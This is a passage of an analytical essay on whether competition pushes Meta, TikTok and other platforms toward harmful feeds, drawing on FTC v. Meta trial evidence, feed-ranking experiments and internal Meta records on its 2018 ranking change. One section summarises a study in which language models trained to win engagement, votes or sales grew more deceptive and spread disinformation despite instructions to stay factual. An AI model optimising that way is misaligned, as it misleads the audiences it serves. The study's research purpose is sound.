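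This is good evidence that TikTok and YouTube compete with Meta, which was the legal question. The competition explanation depends more on the unadjusted shares, because they show how much of the time a feed gains comes from rivals. Suppose a more engaging feed adds 100 minutes to Instagram, drawn from wherever people's time went in the experiment. About 13 come from Facebook, so Meta as a whole gains 87. Another 32 come from YouTube, TikTok and Snapchat, and the remaining 55 from everything else. A single owner of all five apps would therefore gain only 55. If every minute is worth the same, rivalry changes whether the feed is introduced only when it costs Meta the equivalent of between 55 and 87 minutes. Below 55, the single owner would introduce it too. For Facebook, the same calculation gives a narrower range, from 81 to 95.

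The trap described by the economic models is possible on these figures, particularly for Instagram, but most of the time at stake does not come from other social media companies. The estimates are also rough, and TikTok's share of the lost Instagram time could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 18%. "Off the phone" includes other devices, so watching YouTube on a television counts as time away from the apps. The experiment also changed the habits of a few thousand people for a month while their friends carried on as before.

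### When an app disappears

Outages and bans affect everyone at once. In October 2021, Meta's apps went offline for several hours. TikTok use rose most, followed by YouTube. Snapchat, supposedly Meta's closest competitor, gained less than a third as much as TikTok. Reels, Meta's short-video feature, was still new, so Boasberg inferred that people were using TikTok to replace posts from friends as well as similar videos.

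People also move to Facebook and Instagram when rival apps go down. When YouTube failed for 90 minutes in 2018, the number of people using Facebook's mobile app rose by 6% and the time they spent on Facebook rose by 7%. In January 2025, TikTok went offline in the United States for about half a day as a ban approached. Depending on the data source, Americans spent 58% or 72% more time on Instagram than on earlier weekends, and 10% or 12% more on Facebook. Teenagers doubled their time on Instagram. YouTube studied people who opened something else within five minutes of finding TikTok down. Among social and video apps, they spent the most time on Facebook, then Instagram, then YouTube.

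A 72% rise shows that TikTok's absence mattered a great deal to Instagram, but not what fraction of TikTok's lost hours went there. A short outage is also weak evidence of what people would do after months without the app.

India's ban on TikTok in 2020 is more informative about the long run. List used a method called synthetic control, comparing India with a weighted average of other countries chosen to match India's earlier use of Meta's apps. After nine months, time on Facebook had grown by more than 60% in India and not at all in the comparison group. Time on Instagram had grown by 150% in India and about 25% in the comparison group. Reels, which Meta launched on Instagram the same year, may explain part of the Instagram increase. Still, the gap opened quickly, with time on Facebook up by more than 20% within two weeks.

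A more direct test of the competition explanation would compare what Instagram recommended in India and elsewhere, before and after India's TikTok ban. If rivalry makes feeds more harmful, Instagram should have had less reason to show Indians compulsive or divisive content once TikTok was gone. The evidence at trial covered only how long people used the apps.

### An independent experiment

Guy Aridor, an economist at Northwestern University, ran an experiment with no connection to Meta. The main study, described in *Market Definition in the Attention Economy* (Aridor, 2022), used parental-control software to block Instagram or YouTube on people's phones for one or two weeks in April 2021. Of its 374 participants, 124 lost access to Instagram, 127 to YouTube and 123 to neither. Most came from university research pools, so they were younger and better educated than the public.

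People who lost access to Instagram spent 22.7% more time on other social apps. They also spent about 10% more time on messaging apps, although that estimate was marginally significant. People who lost access to YouTube spent 15.1% more time on social apps, but Aridor found no clear shift towards other entertainment apps. The increase in time on social apps supports Boasberg's view that YouTube competes with social networks. Aridor concluded that the market was probably wider than the FTC had defined it and narrower than Meta claimed.

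The experiment also supports the finding that people who lose one of these apps spend much of the freed time away from all of them. Participants' total phone use fell by about 16 minutes a day when they lost Instagram and by about 51 minutes when they lost YouTube, which is roughly how long the average user had been spending on YouTube. The published version, *Measuring Substitution Patterns in the Attention Economy* (Aridor, 2025), again reports that participants shifted substantially to activities away from screens.

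Aridor warns that blocking an app for one person understates what would happen if a whole social network moved. Bursztyn and colleagues (2025), cited by Goodman and colleagues, found that the value people placed on alternative apps rose more when everyone was going to lose TikTok than when only they were. The payment experiment may therefore understate how much time a company could eventually lose to a rival that attracts whole groups of friends.

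### How short recommended video spread

TikTok arrived in the United States in 2018 with a feed that depended very little on who a user knew. Its For You page chooses videos by predicting what each person will want to watch next, and it accounts for more than 70% of time on the app. Young American adults cut their time on Facebook by a quarter as TikTok became popular among them. In 2021 Meta estimated that TikTok was reducing active users' time on Facebook by 4–7%, and by 17–26% among those who had downloaded TikTok.

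Meta responded by copying the format, adding Reels to Instagram in 2020 and to Facebook in 2021. YouTube brought its own version, Shorts, to the United States in March 2021. TikTok told Australian regulators that the three products were "virtually — and deliberately — indistinguishable". Snapchat added a similar feature called Spotlight. Meta's marketing chief testified that Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, had to begin monthly leadership dinners with Mark Zuckerberg by reporting on TikTok's growth and what Meta was doing about Reels.

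Reels was expensive for Meta, which had to build a large recommendation model, redesign its video player and attract people to make the videos. It spent about $4 billion on Reels in 2024. Meta also showed fewer advertisements on Reels than elsewhere, which TikTok estimated would cost it 6% of its advertising revenue in 2022. Accepting that loss suggests that Meta took the threat seriously, but a company facing no threat might have done the same. Meta had also shown few advertisements in its mobile app and in Stories, its disappearing posts, when those were new, and added more once people were using them.

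By January 2025, Americans spent only 17% of their time on Facebook and 7% on Instagram looking at content from friends. The main replacement was content from accounts they didn't follow, especially Reels. Over the previous two years, the share of time spent on friends' content had fallen by almost a quarter on Facebook and more than a third on Instagram. The share spent on Reels had more than doubled on Facebook and more than tripled on Instagram.

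Companies don't always succeed when they copy a rival's features. TikTok tried to become more like Facebook by asking users to import their contacts and adding a tab for friends' videos. A TikTok executive estimated that fewer than 10% of users imported their contacts, and the tab accounts for about 1% of the time people spend on the app. Rivalry can explain why companies try each other's features, but users also affect which ones come to dominate the feed.

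### Six causes, only one of them a rival

The court gave six causes for the shift away from friends' posts. The first was the smartphone, which 35% of Americans owned in 2011 and 91% in 2024. People with smartphones could keep up with friends in group chats, so posting to a feed became less important. The second was mobile data, which became fast and cheap enough for people to watch video anywhere. Neither change depended on competition between Facebook and TikTok.

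The third cause was better AI. Once recommendation systems could search millions of videos for one that suited a particular person, a company no longer had to rely on the accounts that person followed. The fourth was ageing friend lists. Someone who joined Facebook in 2008 might still be connected to people they met once at a party, whose news no longer interests them. A company without rivals would also have faced both changes and had reason to use the new technology to make up for the duller posts.

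TikTok was the fifth cause and the only competitor among them. The sixth was a change in social norms that made people less willing to post publicly. Only about one in twenty active Facebook users shares an original post in the main feed on a given day. Meta's staff wrote that they were running out of friends' posts to show. According to an internal Instagram presentation, the ranking algorithm was unlikely to have caused the decline.

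A shortage of friends' posts explains why Meta had to change the feed, but not why it chose to add an unlimited supply of recommended video. It could have let the feed end sooner or relied more on accounts people had chosen to follow. A business that sells attention would tend to favour unlimited recommended video with or without TikTok.

Phones, fast data and better AI made a product like TikTok possible, and its success then affected other platforms. It could have put competitive pressure on Meta, which was losing users' time and needed to win it back. It could also have influenced Meta by showing that people would watch strangers' videos for hours, which would have been useful even to a monopolist. The timing and the alarm inside Meta are good evidence of pressure. But Meta had already been debating a larger investment in video in 2018, and the YouTube outage that year helped persuade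 it to spend billions. Without TikTok, Meta would probably have moved towards recommended video anyway, though perhaps later and in a different form.

### The FTC's counterarguments

The FTC tried to show that Meta had let its apps get worse because users had nowhere else to go. One argument relied on survey scores that had fallen over the years. Meta had asked people how satisfied they were with its apps and whether the apps cared about users and were good for the world. Meta's head of survey research testified that the scores mainly measured the company's reputation. They rose when Zuckerberg promised to give away much of his wealth, and they differed widely between countries with the same apps but different news.

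Boasberg accepted this explanation. He acknowledged that the surveys reflected some reactions to the products, and that the largest fall followed the Cambridge Analytica scandal, which had exposed problems with Facebook's privacy protections. He was right that the scores are a poor measure of feed quality. One of Meta's studies found no consistent effect of sentiment on how often users posted, commented or liked things, or on advertising revenue. If people who think badly of an app use it just as much, competition for their time gives the company little reason to improve their opinion of it. That is a problem for Rosenquist and colleagues' hope that rivals would compete to be safer.

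The FTC also pointed out that users said they wanted more posts from friends. Boasberg gave more weight to a test in which Facebook showed some people 20% more friends' content and others 20% less. Time on the app barely changed in either case, which he saw as a reason to doubt that users wanted more such posts. The result also suggests that competition was not dictating the mix within that range. If people had preferred more friends' posts, Facebook could apparently have shown them without reducing time on the app.

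A third argument concerned the "Cellophane fallacy" in antitrust law. A monopolist raises its price until customers are close to leaving, so an observer who sees customers switch may wrongly conclude that the market is competitive, even though those customers would have stayed at a fair price. Meta's apps are free, so the FTC treated excessive advertising as the price. Boasberg replied that removing every advertisement made people spend only 7% more time on Facebook, too little to explain the substitution towards TikTok.

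This is a strong answer about advertising, but an app can be bad for its users in other ways. If Facebook's ranking had already made people tired of quarrels, they might have been more willing to leave for TikTok than with a better feed. The experiment without advertisements can't rule this out, because its participants had the same ranking system as everyone else.

The FTC's last main argument was that Meta competed in two markets. It compared Meta to a town's only supermarket, which competes with pet shops once it starts selling pet food but still has no rival for groceries. On this view, Reels competed with TikTok, but friends' posts had no substitute. Boasberg answered that users were already leaving for TikTok before Reels existed. When Meta withheld Reels from some Instagram users, those with Reels spent less time on the ordinary feed than those without it, so users seemed to treat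 the two as alternatives.

Boasberg also held that the FTC had to prove that Meta held a monopoly at the time of judgment, and accepted that a separate market for social networking might have existed in 2012, 2014 or even 2020. His findings therefore offer little support for blaming competition from TikTok for ranking decisions that Facebook made before TikTok's rise.

The FTC appealed, and Meta responded by emphasising how few posts in its feeds now come from friends, according to MediaPost's *Meta Fights FTC Bid To Revive Monopoly Charges* (2026). The US Chamber of Commerce also opposed reviving the case, as Law360's *Chamber Says FTC's Meta Appeal Trying To 'Rewrite' Law* reported. In October 2026 the FTC was still pressing the appeals court to reinstate the case, according to MediaPost's *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta* (2026). A reversal could change the legal market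 definition or the relevant date, but not the evidence of how people spent their time when TikTok went offline.

### Whether the new feeds are worse

Meta offered most of this evidence in its own defence. A company accused of being a monopoly benefits from showing that its rivals are strong, and it could later use the same evidence to explain why it didn't make its feeds safer. This bias is a reason to be more cautious about the interpretation than about the basic facts. TikTok's and YouTube's internal documents also described Meta as a competitor, Aridor independently found substitution between YouTube and social apps, and the FTC produced no substitution data of its own.

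The evidence is less clear on whether the redesigned feeds harm people more. Meta gave Reels to most Instagram users and withheld it from a control group. People with Reels spent 48% more time on the app, opened it over 10% more often and were about 5% less likely to stop using it. Mosseri testified that he couldn't think of anything else that had changed time spent on the app by nearly as much. Boasberg concluded that users seemed to want Reels.

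He may be right. People kept coming back, which is better evidence of enjoyment than a few long sessions would be. If so, the four apps converged partly because people like short videos chosen for them, and any company that served its users well would have built something similar. But the same results would appear if Reels were harder to put down without being more valuable. Some social media use comes from the self-control problems that Allcott, Gentzkow and Song measured, and neither time spent nor return visits can show how much. To find out, researchers would have to ask people with and without Reels whether they regretted the time, or measure their sleep or mood.

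Estimates of the apps' monetary value have the same problem. Goodman and colleagues used what people gave up to keep scrolling in the payment experiment to estimate that the average user gains about $3.40 a day from Facebook and $2.10 from Instagram. This method counts an hour as a benefit if it was hard to give up, even if the person would rather not have spent it. They also simulated splitting Facebook from Instagram and found that it would at best leave users about as well off as before. If advertisers treat the two apps as substitutes, the split would lead to more advertisements. The simulation holds each app's ranking fixed, so it can't show whether two independent companies would run calmer or more compulsive feeds.

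A company can also have competitors and still have considerable freedom of choice. Boasberg found that Meta lacked monopoly power, but he noted that almost every business has some freedom to set its own terms. Meta's advertising revenue reached $161 billion in 2024, and its projected rate of return had risen even as its apps became closer substitutes for TikTok and YouTube. A company in that position could survive losing some of its users' time to rivals, although its shareholders might object.

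No one at the trial measured how much a company would lose by making its feed safer. The outages and bans removed a whole app, and the payments made people cut their use of one by about two-thirds. Recommending fewer enraging posts, or no longer sending teenagers notifications at night, is a much smaller change. Users who would open TikTok if Instagram vanished might not notice it.

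## Experiments on what a less harmful feed costs a platform

Competition can force a harmful design on a company only if the company would lose a lot by making it safer and rivals would gain much of what it lost. If a safer feed would reduce the time users spend on the platform by only a fraction of one per cent, the company's managers must have kept the harmful one for some other reason. They might have overestimated the loss, or known that it was small and still not thought that avoiding the harm justified it.

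Outside researchers have measured the cost mostly with browser extensions that hide or reorder posts after the platform sends them and before the user sees them. The platform doesn't have to cooperate, but the extensions can't change what people see in phone apps. The estimates range from a loss of about a quarter of Facebook's advertising impressions to a slight gain in time spent on X. Much of that difference probably comes from how the researchers changed the feed.

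### What engagement ranking adds to a feed

Changing the ranking is worth the cost to a platform only if the ranking itself does harm, and people who see angry posts may simply follow angry accounts. For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Smitha Milli and colleagues collected two sets of tweets for each of 806 American Twitter users in February 2023: the first ten the ranking system would have shown them, and the ten most recent from accounts they followed. Participants rated all the tweets in random order. The ranked tweets expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations (SD, a measure of how widely ratings normally vary), and more hostility to the reader's political opponents, by 0.24 SD. Among political tweets alone, the difference in anger was 0.75 SD.

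Users' choice of accounts can't explain these gaps. The ranking system had long influenced which accounts people followed and which kinds of tweet brought their writers attention, so it partly shaped the chronological tweets too. The true effect may therefore be larger.

Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes similar amplification in a feed that William Brady and colleagues built themselves. They randomly assigned 2,000 Democrats and Republicans who used Bluesky to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election. Compared with a chronological feed, a feed ranked by predicted engagement increased moral outrage and political content by roughly 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it. Its users came to see their network as more hostile to the other party, although their own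 posting, liking and sharing didn't change significantly. The researchers had no advertising to sell, so the ranking method can cause this kind of amplification without a greedy or partisan owner, though someone still has to choose that method.

The effect on readers is smaller and harder to establish. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used a browser extension to reorder the X feeds of 1,256 Americans during the 2024 campaign. A language model checked each political post for eight features, such as partisan animosity and support for undemocratic practices, and flagged posts with at least four. After three days of observation, the extension moved flagged posts far down one group's feeds for a week. This cut the group's exposure to those posts by 91% and made people feel 2.1 degrees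 warmer towards the opposing party on a 100-degree scale. In a parallel experiment, adding about eleven flagged posts a day made people feel 2.5 degrees colder.

Piccardi and colleagues equate these shifts with about three years of change in American polarisation, but the estimates are weaker than that comparison suggests. The warming could plausibly be anywhere from 0.15 to 4 degrees, and the last survey took place the day after the experiment ended. People reported less anger while scrolling, but not in that final survey.

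In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues paid American users to stay on either X's ranked feed or its chronological one for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023, and 4,965 people completed the study. Neither feed detectably changed polarisation or wellbeing. But people who switched from the chronological feed to the ranked one moved 0.12 standard deviations towards conservative positions on policy and current events. Ranking made conservative posts about 20% more likely to appear and liberal posts about 3% more likely. It also cut posts from news organisations by 58%.

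Gauthier and colleagues cite earlier research that found Twitter's ranking favoured right-wing content when the company introduced it in 2016, well before Elon Musk bought the company, which suggests that the conservative tilt did not begin with him. The absence of any effect on polarisation is consistent with the reordering experiment. Piccardi and colleagues removed nearly all of one hostile kind of post, whereas switching between feeds changes everything at once, and some of the changes may offset each other.

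### The cost of abandoning ranking

Companies lose a lot of engagement when they give up ranking altogether. In Twitter's internal tests, which Milli and colleagues cite, people spent more time on the site with the ranked feed than with the chronological one. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023) reports that the chronological feeds in the 2020 experiment, which showed Facebook and Instagram users more untrustworthy content, also substantially reduced the time they spent on both platforms. Switching to chronological feeds would therefore have lost Meta a lot of engagement without clearly making them less harmful.

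*Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (Kalra, 2025) studied a much larger randomised trial in India, with 8 million users of a TikTok-like platform, in which the platform replaced ranking with randomly selected posts. The study focused on hateful content aimed at minority groups. Exposure to toxic posts fell by 27%, mainly because the users most interested in such posts used the platform less. These users also engaged more with the toxic posts they did see, and survey answers suggested that they had shifted to other platforms.

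The competition explanation predicts this pattern, since it holds that a platform will lose users who want hateful posts if it stops serving them. The 27% fall may also overstate the benefit, because it doesn't count what those users watched elsewhere. But random selection makes a feed worse in almost every respect. Someone who liked both cricket and hateful videos would have lost the cricket videos too, so the experiment can't show how many users would have left if the platform had removed only the hateful ones.

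The X experiment suggests that the engagement a platform loses by dropping its ranked feed may also depend on whether users are already used to that feed. Switching ranking on for people who had used the chronological feed raised a combined measure of engagement by 0.14 SD, while switching it off for people used to it lowered engagement by only 0.06 SD, a drop that could have arisen by chance. Gauthier and colleagues found that people started following accounts the ranked feed had shown them, particularly those of conservative activists, and existing users keep following such accounts when they switch ranking off. A company that abandoned ranking might therefore lose little engagement at first and more later, as people joined who had never followed those accounts. However, the two groups had chosen different feeds before the study, so they may differ in other ways.

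### Hiding toxic posts

A company can keep its ranking system and remove only the worst of what it selects. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025), in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, tested this on 742 people, mostly recruited through Twitter advertisements in July 2022. After two weeks of observation, a browser extension hid toxic text on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube from about half of them for six weeks. It hid any post or comment that an algorithm predicted more than 30% of people would call toxic, meaning rude or disrespectful enough that it might make someone leave a discussion. The extension hid about 7% of what the platforms would have shown, which cut the average toxicity of what people saw by 73%.

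| Daily change per user | Facebook | Twitter | YouTube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active time | −1.3 minutes (9.2%) | −0.4 minutes (not significant) | −0.6 minutes (6.8%) |
| Separate visits | −0.5 (not significant) | −1.4 | −0.9 |
| Advertisements offered | −2.3 (27%) | −0.5 (6%) | Not measured |

This is the strongest experimental evidence that toxicity makes money for platforms. Besides hiding content, the extension led people on Facebook to scroll less, so they loaded 23% fewer posts and comments, even counting the hidden ones. Participants probably didn't make up the difference on their phones, since they also posted less from Twitter's mobile app.

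The 27% fall in Facebook advertisements is less certain. It is three times the proportional fall in time spent, and the researchers had to identify the advertisements afterwards with a language model they had adapted using only 199 posts. They estimated that Facebook and Twitter lost $440 over six weeks across all participants, or less than a dollar per participant.

Higher advertising prices could make up for such a loss if advertisers value calmer content around their ads, but Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues doubt that prices would rise enough. The price of a thousand advertising impressions on Twitter fell from about $1.75 in 2022 to $0.68 in 2023, after Musk's takeover alarmed many advertisers, but rose to $2.23 the next year.

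Participants also spent 1.8 more minutes a day on 38 other websites where the extension hid nothing, mainly social ones such as Reddit. The estimates for the three platforms add up to a loss of about 2.3 minutes a day, so nearly four-fifths of the lost time seems to have moved to sites that still showed toxic posts. The share was much smaller in the payment experiment at Meta's trial, where less than a third of the time people cut from Instagram went to YouTube, TikTok and Snapchat. People who miss a particular kind of content may be more likely to look for it on a similar site than people who are paid to use an app less.

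If these estimates are right, the companies could be in the trap that economists describe. The platforms that hid toxic posts would lose 2.3 minutes per user, but the whole group of sites would lose only 0.5. Suppose showing toxic posts harms the companies by reducing trust and adding legal risk. If that harm is as bad for them as losing between 0.5 and 2.3 minutes per user, a single owner of all the sites would hide the posts, while the three platforms would keep showing them for fear of losing users to the other sites. This calculation is rough, because the Twitter figure could easily be zero and all the estimates have wide margins of error. It also assumes that people wouldn't spend less time on the other sites if those sites hid toxic posts too.

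### Reordering the feed

A company can also move hostile posts further down the feed instead of removing them. In the 2024 version of their paper, Piccardi and colleagues found that this had no statistically significant effect on visits, time spent, likes or reposts, and concluded that a platform could probably do it at little cost to its business. But participants shown fewer hostile posts liked 4.2% of the posts they saw, compared with 5.0% in the control group, a drop of about a sixth. With 727 participants, the researchers couldn't distinguish that drop from chance, but if real, it would worry any company that earned money from engagement. According to ScienceBlog, the version later published in *Science* reports that these participants did spend somewhat less time on X and liked fewer posts in total, though they engaged at slightly higher rates with the posts they saw.

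A bigger and longer experiment had more reassuring results. Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* describes how researchers randomly assigned 9,386 people to their usual feeds or to one of five alternative ranking systems, chosen through a competition. Each alternative ran on Facebook, Reddit and X at once for six months in 2024. Time spent fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, and rose by 0.32 on X. Polarisation also fell by only 0.03 SD on average, and participants reported more negative experiences on social media, although the feeds were meant to improve those experiences.

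Brady's team gave its third group of Bluesky users a feed that pushed down toxic posts and people who post constantly, and favoured posts likely to lead to constructive discussion. These users saw less toxic content and judged more accurately how inappropriate other people found it. After the election, they said they enjoyed Bluesky more than users of the engagement-ranked feed did. Northwestern University presents this as a challenge to the assumption that less toxicity means a worse experience. The result is good evidence against that assumption but weaker evidence about revenue, which also depends on how long people stay.

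Reordering a feed therefore seems to reduce use less than hiding posts does, and much less than giving up ranking. A loss of twenty seconds a day would give rivals little to exploit, but it could still matter to a company that sells attention. At Meta's 2024 advertising revenue, each 1% of lost use would cost about $1.6 billion a year if revenue fell in proportion. A manager might refuse to give that up even if Meta had no rivals, in which case the business model would explain the decision better than competition would.

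These experiments mostly tested political hostility and rudeness among adults. None of them changed what teenagers see or made the feed less compulsive. A feed designed to stop people scrolling late at night would probably cost the platform more, because its purpose would be to reduce the time people spend there.

### Why short tests can mislead a company

Companies use their own A/B tests to learn what they lose by making a feed less harmful, but short tests can be misleading. When YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos, watch time fell at first, but the loss later reversed. Cunningham and colleagues also describe a Facebook test of sending fewer notifications, in which people used the app less at first, but over about a year the loss turned into a gain.

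The delay arises because a notification or a lurid thumbnail produces an extra visit immediately, whereas annoyance builds up slowly, until people mute the app or delete it. Suppose a calmer feed immediately cuts each user's daily use by 2%, but also lowers the share of users who quit each month from 2% to 1.7%. After two weeks, the company sees the 2% loss and has kept only about 15 more users in every 10,000. If nobody new joins, total daily use under the calmer feed overtakes that under the old one in the seventh month and is more than 5% higher after two years. A team that decided after two weeks would reject a change that would have made the company money.

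Tests on individual users miss other effects however long they run. In the experiment by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues, the average toxicity of people's own posts and comments fell by 30% on Facebook and 25% on Twitter when they saw less toxic text. If a platform hid toxic posts from everyone, each user's friends would also become more civil, but an A/B test changes the feed for only a few people while their friends' feeds stay the same. Such a test also can't show how rivals would respond if the company made the change for everyone. Rivals might copy the change, which would lower its cost to the company, or advertise to the users who disliked it.

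The company's losses could also grow over time. People who miss hostile content may take months to move to another site, so a six-week experiment could understate the loss. Companies are also more likely to publicise tests in which restraint helped them. The YouTube and Facebook examples show that short-run losses can reverse, but not how often they do.

If a safer feed is more profitable in the long run, competition should eventually reward the company that adopts it. A company that keeps the harmful feed is then misjudging its own interest, and replacing the chief executive may not correct the mistake as long as teams keep judging changes on two weeks of data. This resembles a structural explanation, but the structure is internal to the company, and managers can change it without their rivals' cooperation by running longer tests or keeping a group of users on the old design for a year.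 If they never checked what a safer feed would cost over a longer period, it is harder for them to claim that competition forced their choice.

### Whether platforms give people what they want

Platforms can reply that people choose what they click on, and this user-demand explanation is partly right. Overall, participants in the Twitter study by Milli and colleagues said they wanted to see the ranked tweets slightly more than the chronological ones, by 0.06 SD. The exception was politics, the subject on which critics worry most about the ranking system, where participants valued the ranked tweets less than the chronological ones, by 0.18 SD.

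Milli and colleagues built a feed from the ten tweets each user said they most wanted. It was less partisan and hostile, mainly because it dropped tweets from the other side and attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the user's opponents were about as common as before, so users evidently do want some hostility when it is aimed at their opponents.

But a platform can reduce hostility without overriding anyone's wishes. The ratings had only three levels, which left many tweets tied. When the researchers broke ties in favour of the less hostile tweet, the feed became much less hostile than both the ranked and the chronological feeds, without giving people more content from their own side.

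Clicks can also come from curiosity rather than enjoyment. In a separate survey experiment with 4,120 people, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues showed some participants more toxic posts than others. Those who saw more were 6.1 percentage points more likely to open the comments, an 18% increase relative to the average, though this earned them nothing extra. The researchers then asked how much participants would need to be paid to read similar posts in future. Participants seemed to want more money to read a hateful post than a neutral one, which suggests that the hateful post made them worse off. Swearing did not raise the amount they wanted, and they found the profane post more entertaining than a milder version. A ranking system that counts clicks would treat the hateful and profane posts as equally successful.

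Kalra's results show that a minority of users have a stronger taste for toxic content, since they sought it out when the feed offered less. Demand explains a good deal of why a platform shows them this content, but not why it should show the same material to people who open it out of curiosity and wish they hadn't.

Even a considered decision to use an app is weaker evidence of benefit than it looks. Bursztyn and colleagues asked college students how much money they would need to stay off TikTok for four weeks while other students kept using it. The average was about $59, which would usually be taken as TikTok's value to them. But the same students would on average have paid about $28 for everyone, including themselves, to be off it.

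These figures fit a trap in which students stay on an app they would rather nobody had. Compared with a world without TikTok, the average student is $28 worse off when everyone uses the app and $87 worse off when they are the only one to leave. TikTok can truthfully say that its users would demand money to leave, but most of that money would compensate them for being left out, a disadvantage that the app's popularity creates.

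These are averages, and some students would miss the app. The experiment also measured the value of TikTok as a whole, so it can't show how much of the burden comes from the ranking and how much from social pressure. It does weaken the claim that competition will give users the feed they want. Students stay on TikTok because everyone else is there, and a rival with a less harmful feed can't offer them that.

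### Simulated users and simulated audiences

Three research teams have used large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, to study dynamics that are hard to test on a live platform. For *Can We Fix Social Media?* (2025), Larooij and Törnberg gave each model a persona and put them on a simple platform where they could post, repost and follow one another. The platform did not rank posts by predicted engagement, but the simulated users still formed like-minded groups, a small elite received most of the attention, and politically extreme users gained disproportionate influence. The researchers then tried six remedies, including hiding engagement counts and promoting posts that appeal across political divides. The improvements were modest, and some remedies eased one problem but worsened another.

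If real users behave the same way, these problems can arise without rival companies or engagement ranking, and a well-meaning owner might struggle to remove them. That would be a partial defence of executives whose reforms failed. But language models learned to write from the internet, including social media, so the simulated users may be imitating habits that people acquired on engagement-ranked feeds. The simulation is also consistent with the experiments on real users, because problems that arise without engagement ranking can still get worse with it, as anger did on Twitter.

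Simulated users can predict some human reactions. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) used 13,835 simulated users to test ways of increasing engagement with verified news. It compared the results for one of these, adding news posts to the feed, with those of a similar experiment on people. The effects went in the same direction and were similar in size once adjusted for the amount of news added. This suggests that simulations could help screen designs early, but it is harder to predict whether people will abandon an app after a year than whether they will click on a news story.

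In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained language models to win customers, voters or social media engagement in simulated contests, and compared the models' gain in success with the change in their honesty.

| Contest | Gain | What increased alongside it |
|---|---|---|
| Selling products | 6.3% more sales | Deceptive marketing, by 14.0% |
| Election campaigns | 4.9% more votes | Disinformation, by 22.3%; populist rhetoric, by 12.5% |
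| Social media posts | 7.5% more engagement | Disinformation, by 188.6%; promotion of harmful behaviour, by 16.3% |

The models became less truthful even when they were instructed to stick to the facts, because the training rewarded whatever won over the audience, and that sometimes included false claims. Repeated A/B tests can produce harmful feeds in much the same way, without anyone intending harm.

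The comparison with companies has limits, though. The increases are relative to each model's starting point, so disinformation could have risen by 188.6% and still be rare. The models also wrote posts, whereas a recommender system chooses among other people's posts. And although El and Zou attribute the dishonesty to competition, their figures don't compare models that had rivals with one that had none. A single seller trained to raise its own sales might learn to deceive customers just as readily. A company's managers can also read their own research and decide that 7.5% more engagement doesn't justify the deception, which a trained model has no way to do.

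## Internal records of what executives and staff knew and decided

Managers at Meta had a lot of research on how their products affected people, and some of their responses to it are now public. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, gave thousands of pages of internal documents to Congress and the Securities and Exchange Commission. From 2023, the states, school districts and families suing Meta and its rivals made many more documents public, along with sworn testimony from executives. People who thought the companies had behaved badly selected most of this material, but it is still the best evidence of who proposed safer designs, who rejected them, and whether anyone mentioned a competitor.

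### The 2018 ranking change

In 2017 Facebook's users were commenting, liking and resharing less, and staff feared that people might eventually stop using the site. Early in 2018 the company began ranking its main feed around a new measure, "meaningful social interactions" (MSI), which gave a post points for the responses it received. Metz's *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* reports the point values from an internal note. A like was worth 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without comment 5, a reply to an event invitation 15, and a substantial comment, message or reshare 30. Facebook could adjust the total for how close the people involved were, multiplying it by 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers.

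Like X's weight for replies, this scale could favour quarrels. Twenty long comments among strangers earned 180 points even after the reduction, while 40 likes from friends earned 40.

Zuckerberg announced the change and gave Facebook's product managers the new goal. He said that passive viewing, especially of video, was worse for people's wellbeing than interacting with others, and that he expected time on Facebook to fall. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) reports from memos and training videos that the company also wanted to reverse the decline in engagement. The two reasons may both have been sincere. In one video an employee spoke of an "ethical duty" not to turn users into zombies, and added that people would probably leave an app that was bad for them.

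Neither report describes anyone warning before the launch that the formula would reward anger. Staff built the first version in little more than a month. They asked over 69,000 people in five countries which interactions they found meaningful, but apparently didn't ask what the posts and comments contained. On this evidence, the harm was unintended at first.

After Facebook changed how it ranked posts in the News Feed in 2018, many users said in surveys that summer that their feeds had got worse. In the autumn, the head of BuzzFeed, an online publisher, complained to Facebook that BuzzFeed's most divisive posts were the ones that spread. A November memo found that links to BuzzFeed and other popular publishers got more clicks when the comments were more negative. By April 2019, researchers were reporting that the change had led a Polish political party to increase its share of negative posts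 from half to 80%.

Neither report quotes anyone at Facebook naming a rival as the reason for the change. Demoting video was also an odd way to compete with YouTube for time. But Facebook readily adjusted the formula when it drove users away. Staff found in April 2018 that the formula was reducing daily use on Android phones in India, and by the end of September they were mixing in more video in 11 countries.

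### Proposals to soften the formula

Staff who wanted to adjust the formula because it was spreading falsehood and anger had a harder time. They focused on a part that boosted a post if people further down a chain of reshares were likely to comment on it or share it again. In early tests, reducing this boost for civic and health information limited the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020.

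Anna Stepanov, who led the team working on the problem, asked Zuckerberg to extend the change to other subjects. She wrote in an April 2020 memo that he was open to testing it, but that "we wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." The recorded objection is therefore a possible loss of engagement. Hagey and Horwitz report no estimate of the loss and no mention of a competitor.

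The condition was also partly circular, because a long, angry comment earned 30 points in MSI. A change that reduced quarrels would therefore tend to lower MSI even if users were happier. Daily users or revenue would have been a better guide to whether Facebook's business could withstand the change.

Facebook later accepted some similar proposals. In the autumn of 2020 it decided to cut the weight of the angry-face reaction to zero, from 1.5 points at the time and 5 originally. In August 2021 it said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts. Zuckerberg was still in charge and TikTok was a stronger rival than before, so competition did not rule out all such changes. But public criticism after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021 had given the company more reason to act, and the new tests covered only part of what Stepanov had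 proposed.

### Hiding like counts

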